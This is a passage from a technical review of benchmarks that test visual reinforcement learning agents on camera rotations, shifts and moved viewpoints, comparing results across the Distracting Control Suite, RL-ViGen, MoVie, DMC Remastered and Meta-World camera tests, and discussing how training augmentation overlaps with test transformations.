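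Warping an image produces no parallax and reveals no new surfaces, so an agent could pass every geometric level by learning to undo a flat rotation or shift, without learning anything about depth. That agent might fail when a real camera moves to one side and the robot's arm hides the object it is reaching for.

The filled-in borders, where a real camera would show scenery, can make the test harder because they look unfamiliar. They can also make it easier for an agent trained on warped images, because they reveal the angle or the shift. The closest real-world equivalents to these levels are modest faults, such as a camera that has rolled in its mount or a misplaced cropping window.

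### Use since 2024

DrQ dates from 2020 and the scores in the table from 2024. No later work seems to have published new results on the rotate and shift levels, so there is little evidence on whether stronger recent agents would score higher when trained with equally little augmentation.

*From Observations to Events* came closest, comparing its agent with SADA on this benchmark. It describes SADA as the leading method tailored to the benchmark and reports slightly better scores for its agent. But the comparison covers only colours and videos, while SADA's main advance over earlier methods was in handling rotations and shifts, so the result does not show which agent is more robust on the benchmark as a whole.

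*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) keeps the 2020 levels, testing five tasks at color_hard, video_easy and video_hard. *SegDAC* (2025) criticises the 2020 benchmark as too simple to reflect realistic visual complexity and instead uses a new set of manipulation tests in the ManiSkill3 simulator. *VIGOR* uses five of the same six Control Suite tasks but replaces Cup Catch with Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. Cup Catch raises DrQ's averages so much that a mean over *VIGOR*'s tasks would not be comparable with the bottom row of the table even if the image transformations were identical.

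Almuzairee, the benchmark's first author, has also moved on to other problems. Almuzairee's dissertation reprints the 2024 results, with DrQ's averages unchanged at 184 and 322, and the later chapters cover robots that lose some of their cameras and faster training for a real robot arm. Training for the real arm includes small random changes to the camera's position, angle and field of view, but these are not a test of unseen views.

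## Test sets that move the camera

A simulator has to render the scene from a new camera position to produce real parallax. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) does this for tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Researchers can apply its camera, colour and background changes separately or together.

### A camera on a sphere

The camera sits on a sphere centred on the robot. A horizontal angle $\phi$ and a vertical angle $\theta$ set its position on the sphere, and the radius $r$ sets its distance from the robot. A fourth number, the roll, turns the camera about its line of sight, which tilts the picture. The camera's other two rotations are not random, because the software aims it at the robot. In Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the aim follows the body as it moves. In tasks with a fixed camera, such as cartpole, the aim stays on the starting position.

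A single difficulty number $b$, from 0 to 1, limits all four:

$$|\phi|,\ |\theta|,\ |\text{roll}| \le 90^\circ \times b, \qquad (1-0.5b)\,r_0 \le r \le (1+1.5b)\,r_0,$$

where $r_0$ is the usual distance. In most tasks the camera must also stay in the upper front part of the sphere. The exception is Reacher, whose usual camera looks down from above.

Stone and colleagues benchmarked an easy level at $b = 0.1$ and a medium level at $b = 0.2$. The code from Google Research also defines a hard level at $b = 0.3$. The last column of the table below shows the robot's approximate size in the image relative to its size in the training view, $r_0/r$.

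| $b$ | Level | Largest angle | Distance | Size in the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | easy | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.87 to 1.05 |
| 0.2 | medium | 18° | 0.90 to 1.30 | 0.77 to 1.11 |
| 0.3 | hard (code only) | 27° | 0.85 to 1.45 | 0.69 to 1.18 |
| 1.0 | maximum | 90° | 0.50 to 2.50 | 0.40 to 2.00 |

At every difficulty, three quarters of the range of camera distances lies beyond the usual distance, so the robot looks smaller in most tests than it did in training.

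The usual camera squarely faces the vertical plane in which the walker moves. Moving the camera sideways around the walker by an angle $\phi$ multiplies the width of the walker's image by about $\cos\phi$, which reduces it by 1 percent at 9 degrees, 5 percent at 18 and 11 percent at 27. At 90 degrees the camera looks along the plane, and the swing of the legs nearly disappears. Missing information could therefore explain a low score near $b = 1$, but it is a poor explanation for a low score at $b = 0.2$.

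The suite's camera turns to face the robot, so the walker stays near the middle of the frame. The shift levels of DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2 push the walker towards the edge, so they test something different. The suite's camera roll is the closest match to that benchmark's rotation levels.

The suite has a static setting, with one random camera pose per episode, and a dynamic one, in which the camera starts from a random pose and then drifts. The camera has a velocity $v$, which changes by a small random amount $\varepsilon$ at every time step, and the pose $c$ follows the velocity:

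$$v_n = v_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n, \qquad c_n = c_{n-1} + v_n.$$

For a given $b$, the software clips the camera's pose and speed to fixed limits. Raising $b$ raises both limits, so at harder dynamic levels the camera can stray further and move faster. The roll, for instance, can change by at most $3.6b$ degrees per step. Its full range is $180b$ degrees, so the camera needs at least 50 steps to roll from one extreme to the other at any difficulty.

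### Agents trained in the ordinary view

Stone and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and QT-Opt. SAC has an actor and a critic, like the agents described earlier, while QT-Opt has no actor and searches for the action that its critic rates highest. They ran each algorithm without augmentation, with one random crop per image (RAD) and with an average over two crops (DrQ). They used six tasks, with five seeds per task, and trained for 500,000 simulator steps. The agents date from 2021, and later ones may do better.

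In the first experiment, the agents trained in the plain Control Suite and were then tested zero-shot on each kind of change separately. The best agents, all of which used cropping, lost half their score at $b = 0.2$ on the camera scale.

That is a large loss for a modest change of view. At this level the average roll is only about 9 degrees in either direction, and the sideways angle makes the body look only slightly narrower. Nearly all the images must still show what the task requires, so a policy almost certainly exists that scores much better than the ones these agents learned.

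The same agents lost half their score at 0.6 on the colour scale. They also lost half when less than 10 percent of an unfamiliar scene was blended into the background. These numbers cannot be used to rank the three kinds of change, because their difficulty scales have no common unit.

The experiment also does not show which part of the camera change lowered performance. A single number controls orbit, distance and roll together, so an agent that fails when the camera rolls can have the same curve as one that fails when the camera is farther away. The code accepts separate limits for each, so testing roll alone would need only a small change to the settings.

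Whether the camera stayed still or drifted made no visible difference in this experiment, possibly because the drift is gradual. The agents judge speed from three stacked frames, and the walker agent receives every second frame, so its stack spans four simulator steps. If the camera updates at every step, the roll changes by less than 3 degrees within a stack at $b = 0.2$.

### The combined benchmark trains with the distractions

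Stone and colleagues also proposed a benchmark that applies all three changes at once. The easy level sets the camera and colour changes to 0.1 and uses 4 background videos, and the medium level sets them to 0.2 and uses 8. The distractions are present during training as well as testing, so the agent has already seen the range of cameras on which it is scored. The benchmark measures how well an agent can learn while the view keeps changing.

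Later papers often use the suite as a zero-shot test for agents trained in the plain environment. "Medium" scores from these papers come from a different experiment than the original benchmark's medium scores, even when the camera settings are identical.

The original mean returns over the six tasks were as follows.

| Agent | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
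| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

To judge how low these scores are, Stone and colleagues ran a "blind" version of the medium level with the camera facing backwards, so that the agent saw nothing relevant to the task. In the dynamic medium setting, ordinary agents scored barely higher than the blind ones. Random cropping more than doubles the score in the plain environment but adds only 3 points to SAC's score in this setting.

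The ranking of the algorithms also changes. Without distractions, SAC and QT-Opt with cropping perform about equally well. On the easy static level, QT-Opt with RAD scores 317 and SAC with RAD scores 182. Tuning does not easily explain QT-Opt's lead, because earlier researchers had tuned SAC with DrQ on images from these tasks but had tuned QT-Opt only on state readings. However, when agents trained without distractions were tested zero-shot on new colours, the SAC versions performed better than the QT-Opt versions.

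The three changes also do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. For each one, Stone and colleagues divided an agent's score with that change alone by its score without distractions. If the effects were independent, multiplying the three ratios would give the ratio for the combined benchmark. For QT-Opt with RAD at the dynamic medium level, the prediction is

$$\underbrace{0.52}_{\text{camera}} \times \underbrace{0.91}_{\text{colour}} \times \underbrace{0.83}_{\text{background}} \approx 0.39,$$

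but the measured ratio was 0.13. The measured ratio fell below the prediction in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. SAC with RAD on the easy static level had a predicted ratio of 0.24 and a measured one of 0.22.

The extra loss could arise because a changed camera makes a changed background harder to ignore. It could equally come from difficulty in learning, since all these agents trained with the distractions they faced in the test. An agent that gets little reward early on gathers poor data, and three obstacles at once may keep it at that stage for most of its 500,000 steps. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the multiplication with agents trained in the plain view.

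Agents that trained with camera changes at $b = 0.2$ kept between 45 and 61 percent of their undistracted score, while agents that had never seen a moved camera kept about half at the same level. Half a million steps of training on the right range of views therefore helped very little.

Stone and colleagues write that agents did better when trained with moving distractions than with fixed ones, for both cameras and backgrounds. Their ratios for the two benchmark levels support this only for backgrounds. For cameras, all four cropping agents have a lower ratio with moving distractions than with fixed ones at both levels.

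One later data set suggests that the images were not the main obstacle. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues) uses the Distracting Control Suite to record a million steps per data set from agents of varying skill. The locomotion recordings have either no distraction, a fixed random camera with a new background and body colour, or a moving camera with a video background and a new body colour. The recorded agents acted on state readings, so the distractions did not affect their behaviour. A second agent then learns from the recordings alone.

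The simplest such learner copies the expert's action for each image. Its mean returns, next to those of a copy that reads the state directly, were:

| Task | Copy from state | No distraction | Static | Dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

On the walker, a network can evidently learn to act well from moving-camera images when every image comes with the correct action. The reinforcement learning agents of Stone and colleagues scored between 31 and 112 on Walker Walk at the dynamic medium level. Ortiz and colleagues put the mean return of random actions at 40, so some of those agents had learned nothing useful. The comparison is loose because the backgrounds differ and the camera ranges may too, but it suggests that learning from reward is a large part of the difficulty. The cheetah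 and humanoid results show that training on correct actions is not always enough.

DMC-VB is not a zero-shot test either, because Ortiz and colleagues evaluate on new backgrounds and camera poses drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They also test each agent every 20,000 training steps and report its best result, which raises the scores slightly. Because colours, backgrounds and cameras change together, no drop in score can be attributed to the camera alone.

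### Small movements, tested separately

Grigsby and Qi isolated the camera in one of their tests. Their suite, DMC Remastered, gives each altered environment a number, called a visual seed, that sets its appearance, including the camera's position and rotation. It draws both from ranges that vary by robot type and allow only small shifts and tilts. Grigsby and Qi kept several ranges narrower than necessary so that current agents could make some progress.

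The table gives returns in the training view and with only the camera changed. The SAC+AE agent learns to reconstruct its input images. SAC+AUG trains on random shifts of up to four pixels, and SAC+CJ+AUG also trains on images with shuffled colours.

| Task | SAC+AE | SAC+AUG | SAC+CJ+AUG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup Catch | 647 → 490 | 935 → 873 | 956 → 890 |
| Cartpole Balance | 943 → 377 | 987 → 878 | 984 → 877 |
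| Walker Walk | 644 → 146 | 919 → 518 | 925 → 460 |
| Finger Spin | 622 → 76 | 917 → 442 | 799 → 389 |
| Cheetah Run | 388 → 36 | 713 → 259 | 669 → 279 |
| Hopper Stand | 632 → 8 | 878 → 195 | 848 → 188 |

Under these small camera changes, SAC+AUG keeps nearly all of its return only on Cup Catch and Cartpole Balance. It loses 44 percent on Walker Walk and 78 percent on Hopper Stand, a task in which a one-legged robot has to stay upright. The view that many agents cope with such changes therefore needs qualifying.

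SAC+AE, the only agent they tested that never trains on randomly cropped images, shows the largest drop in performance. They suggest that a random crop resembles a slight sideways movement of the camera. The results for CURL are consistent with this. It trains on crops from a larger rendering, which may shift the image by more than four pixels, and its return on Walker Walk fell only from 623 to 533. That left it slightly above SAC+AUG, although it had started well below.

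On Walker Walk, training on shuffled colours raised the return under new body colours from 551 to 853, while the return under new cameras went from 518 to 460. An agent can become much more robust to photometric change without becoming more robust to a moved camera, and a benchmark that averages the two would hide this.

RL-ViGen, which Yuan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, has an even gentler camera test for the Control Suite. The software moves the camera by a random offset, drawn separately for each of the three axes. Park and colleagues report that the offset is uniform between −0.08 and 0.08 at the easy level and between −0.15 and 0.15 at the hard level.

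The pinhole formula from earlier gives a sense of scale. Take a focal length of 100 pixels, which is about right for an 84-pixel image with a 45-degree field of view, and a body 3 metres away. A sideways offset of 0.15 metres then moves the body by

$$\frac{100 \times 0.15}{3} = 5 \text{ pixels},$$

and an offset of 0.08 moves it by 2.7. Weak augmentation already shifts training images by up to four pixels. On these assumptions the easy level stays within the displacements that the agent has practised, and the hard level goes only slightly beyond them. An offset of 0.15 towards or away from the robot changes its size by about 5 percent. Parallax is present but tiny.

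Park and colleagues' results agree with this. They tested TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of the task and has no special protection against visual change. They single out the hard levels of background colours, background videos and light colours as those where its score collapses, and do not include camera position. An agent could do well on this camera test and still fail at the medium level of the Distracting Control Suite, where the camera can swing and tilt by 18 degrees.

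### Larger changes for hands and arms

RL-ViGen's harder camera test uses Adroit, a simulated human-like hand that opens a door, hammers a nail and turns a pen. Yuan and colleagues trained every agent with one fixed view, then tested it zero-shot at two levels that change the camera's position, orientation and field of view. They illustrate the levels with sample images but don't list ranges, so it is hard to compare the size of the changes with those in other suites.

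At the easy level, most methods kept some of their ability, which Yuan and colleagues credit to training with small random shifts. PIE-G and SGQN did best. PIE-G uses an encoder from a network trained on photographs, and SGQN learns to rely on the pixels that matter most to its value estimates. At the hard level, nearly every method failed except SGQN.

Yuan and colleagues think that SGQN's focus on important pixels helps it learn where objects are relative to one another. Another possible explanation is that it ignores the background, which changes behind the hand when the camera moves. The advantage depends on the scene, since SGQN did poorly at indoor navigation, where the camera shows a room full of objects from the agent's position.

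The contents of RL-ViGen's robot-arm tests are less clear. The tests use Robosuite, a simulator for tasks such as opening a door or lifting a block, and have easy, hard and extreme levels. Park and colleagues describe the levels as ready-made scenes that combine their seven kinds of change, one of which is camera position. Yuan and colleagues describe new backgrounds at the easy level, moving lights and a recoloured arm at the hard level, and video backgrounds at the extreme level, but mention no camera change. Anyone citing a Robosuite score as evidence about viewpoint should check the scene files first. Even if the camera does move, so much else changes with it that the score cannot isolate the camera's effect.

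*MoVie* (Yang, Ze and Xu, 2023) tests only camera changes, in four settings. In the novel view, the camera moves sideways and vertically to a new fixed position but still points at the same target. In the moving view, it travels back and forth along a set path. The shaking view adds random noise to the camera's position at every time step. The last setting changes the field of view once, before the test.

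MoVie takes agents trained in a single view on 11 Control Suite tasks, 4 tasks for a robot arm called xArm, and 3 Adroit tasks, and adapts them during the test. It keeps the learned model of the task frozen and adjusts the image encoder until the model's predictions match what the camera shows next. This uses no rewards, but the agent is still learning in the altered environment, so only the scores without adaptation are zero-shot. Each cell below gives the score without adaptation first and the adapted score second.

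| Setting | Control Suite (return) | xArm (success, %) | Adroit (success, %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel view | 396 → 623 | 16 → 46 | 8 → 34 |
| Moving view | 606 → 674 | 20 → 42 | 15 → 45 |
| Shaking view | 442 → 558 | 42 → 45 | 30 → 63 |
| New field of view | 527 → 771 | 34 → 75 | 31 → 68 |

MoVie adds two layers to the encoder that can shift, rotate, stretch and skew an image or its features. In effect, they learn an approximation of the function $U$ that undoes a transformation. Changing the field of view is close to a plain zoom, which these layers can reverse except at the edges, and MoVie's scores after adaptation are highest for this change in all three groups of tasks. The layers cannot undo the parallax from a new camera position.

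The shaking view gives some evidence about the effect of camera speed. On Finger Spin, the unadapted agent scores 637 with the moving view and 90 with the shaking one. The noise scrambles the apparent motion between stacked frames much more than a smooth camera path does. On Walker Walk, however, the agent scores 633 with the moving view and 662 with the shaking one, so the difficulty of a camera test is hard to judge from the label "dynamic" alone.

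Difficulty within one setting matters just as much. Yang and colleagues tested the unadapted agent on Cheetah Run at three levels of novel view, and it scored 266, 90 and 49 from easiest to hardest. Their main results use the middle level. Had they used the easy one, the agent's reported score on this task would have been about three times as high.

### The camera suites side by side

The Distracting Control Suite has two rows here because its zero-shot experiment and its combined benchmark differ in what the agent sees during training.

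| Suite | What moves | Range | Static or dynamic | What training contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distracting Control Suite, camera-only test | position on a sphere, distance, roll | up to $90b$ degrees; distance $1-0.5b$ to $1+1.5b$ | both | the usual view |
| Distracting Control Suite, combined benchmark | the same, plus colours and backgrounds | $b$ = 0.1 or 0.2 | both | the same distractions as the test |
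| RL-ViGen, Control Suite | camera position | ±0.08 or ±0.15 on each axis | static | the usual view |
| RL-ViGen, Adroit | position, orientation, field of view | two levels, illustrated by images | no movement described | one fixed view |
| MoVie | position or field of view | three levels for the novel view | static (novel view, field of view); dynamic (moving, shaking) | one fixed view; MoVie itself also adapts during the test |
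| DMC-VB, locomotion | viewpoint, plus colours and backgrounds | random draws from the training distribution | both | recordings with the same kinds of distraction |
| DMC Remastered, camera-only test | position and rotation | small, set for each type of robot | static | the usual view |

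## Meta-World: what its splits hold out

Meta-World's own splits hold out goals or tasks, not views, so anyone who wants to use it to test geometric transformations has to choose the tasks, the camera and the size of the change.

### Goals and tasks

The splits ML1, ML10 and ML45 are for meta-learning, in which an agent trains on some tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. ML1 uses a single task, such as moving the gripper to a point, and holds out positions of the goal or the object. ML10 has 10 training tasks and ML45 has 45, and each holds out 5 other tasks for testing. MT10 and MT50 hold out no tasks, because an agent is tested on the same 10 or 50 tasks it trained on.

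In ML1, ML10 and ML45, the software replaces the goal's position in the standard observation with zeros, so the agent has to find the goal by trial and error. McLean and colleagues let agents practise for 10 episodes before testing them on held-out tasks, so those scores aren't zero-shot.

ML1 does test one kind of geometric change, because it moves the goal to new positions in the world. An agent that does well on ML1 can handle goal positions it did not train on, but its score does not measure how it would respond to a moved camera.

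Even on the official sets, scores from different years may not be comparable, because Meta-World's developers replaced the reward functions some time after the first release. McLean and colleagues count this among the benchmark's undocumented changes. The reward for solving the pick-and-place task was about 1,200 per step under the old functions (V1) and is 10 under the new ones (V2). *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) already attributed the gap between its baseline scores and the original ones to this change.

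Researchers continued to compare results across versions. In one published comparison on MT10, MOORE succeeded 88.7 percent of the time and an older method, soft modularization, 71.8 percent, but MOORE had trained on V2 and soft modularization on V1. When McLean and colleagues trained both on V2, MOORE succeeded 83.2 percent of the time and soft modularization 84.9 percent, so MOORE's 17-point lead disappeared.

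This problem affects success rates too. The scale of the reward doesn't change what counts as a success, but the reward determines what a reinforcement learning agent learns. Another method, PaCo, succeeded 26.2 percent of the time after training on V1 and 73.6 percent after training on V2. Meta-World+ keeps both versions and lets users choose. Visual tests on Meta-World should also name the version, since a difference of 47 points could hide the differences between visual methods.

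### The Shift Hard test

Almuzairee and colleagues built a geometric test for five Meta-World tasks and called it Shift Hard, like the hard shift level of their Control Suite benchmark. The test shifts the images from a single fixed camera. Agents train for a million simulator steps in 200-step episodes, with five training runs per method. Each trained agent then gets 50 test episodes.

All the agents except plain DrQ also train on strong augmentation, here random shifts of up to 16 pixels. The naive version uses the shifted images everywhere, SVEA uses them only when it updates the critic, and SADA uses them in selected places in both the actor's and the critic's updates. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs, and the bottom row averages the tasks.

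| Task | DrQ | Naive augmentation | SVEA | SADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door Open | 2 ± 2 | 51 ± 12 | 28 ± 7 | 59 ± 9 |
| Peg Unplug Side | 2 ± 1 | 33 ± 27 | 32 ± 13 | 70 ± 18 |
| Sweep Into | 3 ± 2 | 76 ± 9 | 42 ± 8 | 74 ± 8 |
| Basketball | 0 ± 0 | 48 ± 31 | 18 ± 16 | 75 ± 16 |
| Push | 2 ± 2 | 43 ± 23 | 28 ± 4 | 61 ± 16 |
| Mean | 2 | 50 | 30 | 68 |

DrQ almost never succeeds in the shifted episodes, while SADA succeeds in most of them. A failure to learn the tasks can't explain this difference, because the two methods learn at a similar rate in the ordinary view.

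The shifts may be very large in physical terms. If the image's 84 pixels span about a metre of table, each pixel covers 12 millimetres, and a 16-pixel shift displaces everything by 19 centimetres. But the gripper and the object shift together, so the gap between them stays the same, and a policy that used only that gap could still reach the object. DrQ probably relies on absolute positions in the image, or its encoder produces unfamiliar features once everything has moved.

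SADA's lead is less secure on single tasks than on average. Its five-task mean is significantly higher than that of every other method, but Peg Unplug Side is the only task on which it significantly beats all three. On Sweep Into, naive augmentation does slightly better. The spread between runs is also informative. With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 48 percent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

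$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ points}.$$

The naive agent's spread of 31 points on Basketball is far larger than that, so its training runs must have differed widely, and some may hardly have learned the task. Its average of 48 percent probably doesn't represent a typical run.

The test includes no rotations and no easier level, so the 68 percent result applies only to image shifts. As with the Control Suite levels, the paper gives no pixel range, so some test shifts may exceed the 16 pixels used in training. Drawer World, another visual variant of Meta-World, changes textures but not geometry, so it belongs with the colour and video tests.

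### Moving the camera in small steps

Meta-World's scene files define several fixed cameras, including corner, corner2, corner3 and topview. The simplest camera test would be to train with one and test with another. These four cameras allow twelve such pairs, but the changes in viewpoint are large and irregular, so the pairs can't show how performance declines as a camera gradually moves away from its training position.

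An evaluation can also use several cameras without testing transfer between them. *Learning Manipulation by Predicting Interaction* (2024) averages its Meta-World success rates over five tasks, two viewpoints and three seeds. Readers can't tell from this average how a policy trained with one camera would perform with the other.

Tao and Huang (2026), in *Reading Geometric Anchors*, moved the camera in small steps. They used imitation learning on eight Meta-World tasks, with 400 demonstrations per task from a single camera 1.5 metres from the point it looks at. For testing, they swung the camera sideways around the table (azimuth) or raised it (elevation) by up to 30 degrees, but never both at once. They varied the camera's distance only in a second simulator, ManiSkill3. They ran 100 episodes at each camera position.

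One of their baselines, Diffusion Policy, was trained only on the original view, so its scores are the closest thing here to a test of a single-view agent. The table shows its success rates in percent as the camera swings sideways.

| Task | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 30° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window Close | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 52 |
| Coffee Button | 100 | 100 | 99 | 88 | 73 | 69 |
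| Door Open | 98 | 92 | 87 | 35 | 15 | 31 |
| Pick Place | 93 | 43 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Basketball | 86 | 26 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly | 99 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf Place | 92 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bin Picking | 99 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 96 | 52 | 39 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

Almost none of these tasks has a success rate near the mean. The five lowest-scoring tasks require the arm to grip an object and put it somewhere. Swinging the camera by 5 degrees cuts their average success from 94 to 25 percent, and it falls to 4 percent at 10 degrees. The other three tasks only require pushing or pulling, and they still average 95 percent at 10 degrees. Raising the camera by 5 degrees cuts the gripping tasks' average to 12 percent.

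Across all the changed views, sideways and raised, this policy averages 30.3 percent, while Tao and Huang's method, ReGeoAnch, averages 86.6 percent. The method estimates the depth of each pixel and assigns the resulting points to fixed grids around the robot and its gripper, so a given spot on the table ends up in the same grid cell whichever camera is used.

But ReGeoAnch also had much richer training. An image generator redrew the recorded demonstrations from other camera positions, covering the whole range of test angles. Training therefore included synthetic approximations of the test views, though not the simulator's own images of them. The policy also receives the camera's exact position. Diffusion Policy with the same synthetic pictures averages 62.5 percent, so the added views alone close more than half of the gap between 30.3 and 86.6 percent. Tao and Huang also trained a separate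 policy for each direction of camera movement, rather than one policy for both.

Only the ManiSkill3 tests used camera angles outside the synthetic range. With the camera 10 degrees beyond its training range sideways, ReGeoAnch averaged 87.0 percent, while the policy trained on the original view alone reached 9.5 percent. With the camera 10 degrees too high, the figures were 56.8 and 3.8 percent.

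### Reinforcement learning with moved cameras

Few reinforcement learning studies seem to have tested new camera positions on Meta-World. In *Learning View-Invariant World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2025) moved the camera 10 to 90 degrees from its training position and, in a second test, shook it continuously. Their agent, ReViWo, learns control offline, from a fixed set of recorded steps and rewards, with all images taken by one camera. Its image encoder first trains on scenes filmed from many positions, learning to separate a scene's contents from the camera's position. The control data therefore exclude the test views, but the encoder has already trained on varied views.

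Pang and colleagues report that ReViWo stays robust in both tests while other methods degrade. Their main Meta-World tasks are Door Open, Drawer Open and Window Close. Door Open and Window Close are among the three tasks on which Diffusion Policy did best, and it averaged 90.6 percent on Window Close with no protection against camera changes. An offset of 90 degrees is much harder than anything Tao and Huang tried, but success on these tasks is weak evidence about tasks where the gripper must pick something up.

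Later tests of ReViWo's encoder, all with imitation learning, gave very uneven results. Tao and Huang measured 74.2 percent on Meta-World and 43.9 percent on ManiSkill3. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* reports 38 percent from unseen views on a Robosuite-based block-lifting task and practically zero on four harder ones. The encoder's earlier training may have helped on Meta-World, because Tao and Huang started from the released version. Pang and colleagues collected its many-view training images in simulators, and those images may have shown Meta-World's table from many sides.

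Studies on other robot-arm tasks also tend to vary the view during training. In *ManiVID-3D*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained reinforcement learning agents on ten tasks of their own. The agents receive 3D point clouds from depth cameras, and one of the two cameras is placed randomly during training.

*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) has a cleaner split. It uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Training includes camera rotations from 0 to 20 degrees in steps of 4, and the test adds 24 and 28 degrees. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the model succeeded 71.0 percent of the time on the training angles, 27.9 percent at 24 degrees and 20.6 percent at 28. With the paper's own method, it succeeded 70.4, 38.3 and 32.9 percent of the time. The two policies perform about equally well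 on the training angles, but the paper's method does 10 to 12 points better on the new ones. A test confined to the training range, like the one behind ReGeoAnch's 86.6 percent, would not have shown that difference.

### Why robot arms are less forgiving

On the Control Suite, the best agents trained in the ordinary view lost half their score when the camera could swing and tilt by up to 18 degrees. Diffusion Policy's success rate on the gripping tasks fell by nearly three quarters at 5 degrees. The comparison is loose because the learning methods and scoring differ, but there are good reasons to expect robot arms to be more sensitive to camera changes.

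A walker that misjudges its lean slightly can correct itself on the next step, whereas a gripper has to close where the object is. Suppose a policy reads positions from the image as if the camera had never moved. After a 5-degree swing, an object 20 centimetres from the point the camera looks at can appear displaced by about

$$0.20 \times \frac{5\pi}{180} \approx 0.017 \text{ metres}.$$

An error of 1.7 centimetres can make the gripper's fingers close beside a small object or make a nut miss its peg, but it hardly affects pushing a window shut.

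*Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* reports similar results in its Robosuite-based tests. Even after training on 10 camera positions, policies with an ordinary pretrained encoder did worse on 15 new ones. Success at lifting a block fell from 97 to 77 percent, and success at inserting a pod into a coffee machine, which requires precision, fell from 63 percent to less than 1.

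Manipulation tasks also tend to involve several steps that must all succeed. If reaching, gripping, carrying and releasing each still work 80 percent of the time in the altered view, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds in only $0.8^4 \approx 41$ percent of episodes. A success rate does not measure partial progress. In two of Tao and Huang's ManiSkill3 recordings, one policy lifted its cube and another pushed its cube close to the target, but both episodes counted as failures. On Walker Walk, by contrast, a figure that stays upright for a while before falling still receives some reward.

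A robot arm that misses can sometimes open its gripper and try again. A reinforcement learning agent makes mistakes during training and may learn to recover from them, while a policy that copies demonstrations sees few mistakes to learn from. Camera tests with imitation learning may therefore overstate how fragile a reinforcement learning agent would be. DrQ's 2 percent on Shift Hard casts doubt on this, but that test shifts a flat image instead of moving the camera. Nobody seems to have run Tao and Huang's series of angles on a reinforcement learning agent trained with a single Meta-World camera.

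## What the agent saw in training, and when a transformation is really held out

The camera angles in Tao and Huang's Meta-World test were missing from the recorded demonstrations, but they appeared in the redrawn images that the method also trained on. The Control Suite tests with rotated and shifted images have the same problem, because the highest-scoring agents had trained on rotated and shifted copies of their own images.

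### Three strengths of holding out

The usual definition of a zero-shot test ignores what the augmentation contained. For a test that rotates the image by 30 degrees, there are three possibilities:

| Strength | What training contained | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | the same transformation as augmentation, over a range that includes the test | rotations up to 180 degrees |
| Out of range | the same family of transformations, at other values | rotations up to 15 degrees |
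| New family | no rotations in any form | changes of colour only |

In all three cases the transformation is absent from the simulator. Only in the last is the whole family absent from the augmentations too.

Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, question whether an agent that succeeds on tests that its training covered can really extrapolate. They point out that augmentation can turn the training images into ones that the test could also produce. Their example is random convolution, which recolours the training images with a randomly weighted filter. Researchers then test the agents in environments with random colours.

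In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) treat the same overlap as the purpose of augmentation. They expect an agent to generalise better if the training alterations are varied enough to include those in the test. Training on the expected changes is sensible if an engineer knows that a camera may roll in its mount, but it gives little reason to expect the agent to cope with a change that nobody anticipated.

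Scores from Hansen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the match between training and test images matters. They trained their method, SVEA, with either random convolution, which recolours the image, or random overlay, which blends photographs into it. Averaged over five Control Suite tasks with random colours, the convolution version scores 895 and the overlay version 889, practically a tie. With video backgrounds, plain DrQ scores 578. The convolution version scores 109 points more (687), and the overlay version, whose training images are a closer match, scores 270 more (848).

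Batra and Sukhatme also argue that augmentation needs data for every possible variation in task-irrelevant features, which can be impractical. This is a serious problem for backgrounds but a much smaller one for flat image transformations. A rotation has one parameter and a shift has two, so random sampling soon covers either family densely. A high score on a rotation test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of rotations used in augmentation.

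### The small shifts that papers leave uncounted

Hansen and colleagues call their base agent "unaugmented" although it trains on small random shifts. In VIGOR, Park and colleagues shift every training image by up to four pixels. They deliberately keep no unshifted copies and use the shifted images as the stable reference for more heavily altered ones.

Under this convention, rotation in DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2 is a new family of transformations for DrQ. Shifts are a family it saw in training, though probably at smaller values. The rotation test is therefore a stricter test of how DrQ handles unseen transformations than the shift test.

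Hansen and colleagues compared the critic's estimates in fully trained DrQ agents before and after altering the same observations. Even small shifts changed the estimates, although the agents had trained on such shifts throughout.

"Weak shifts only" would be a more accurate label than "unaugmented". Removing the shifts would give a cleaner baseline, but agents often learn poorly without them, as SAC did in Stone and colleagues' tests without distractions.

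### Which network sees the altered images

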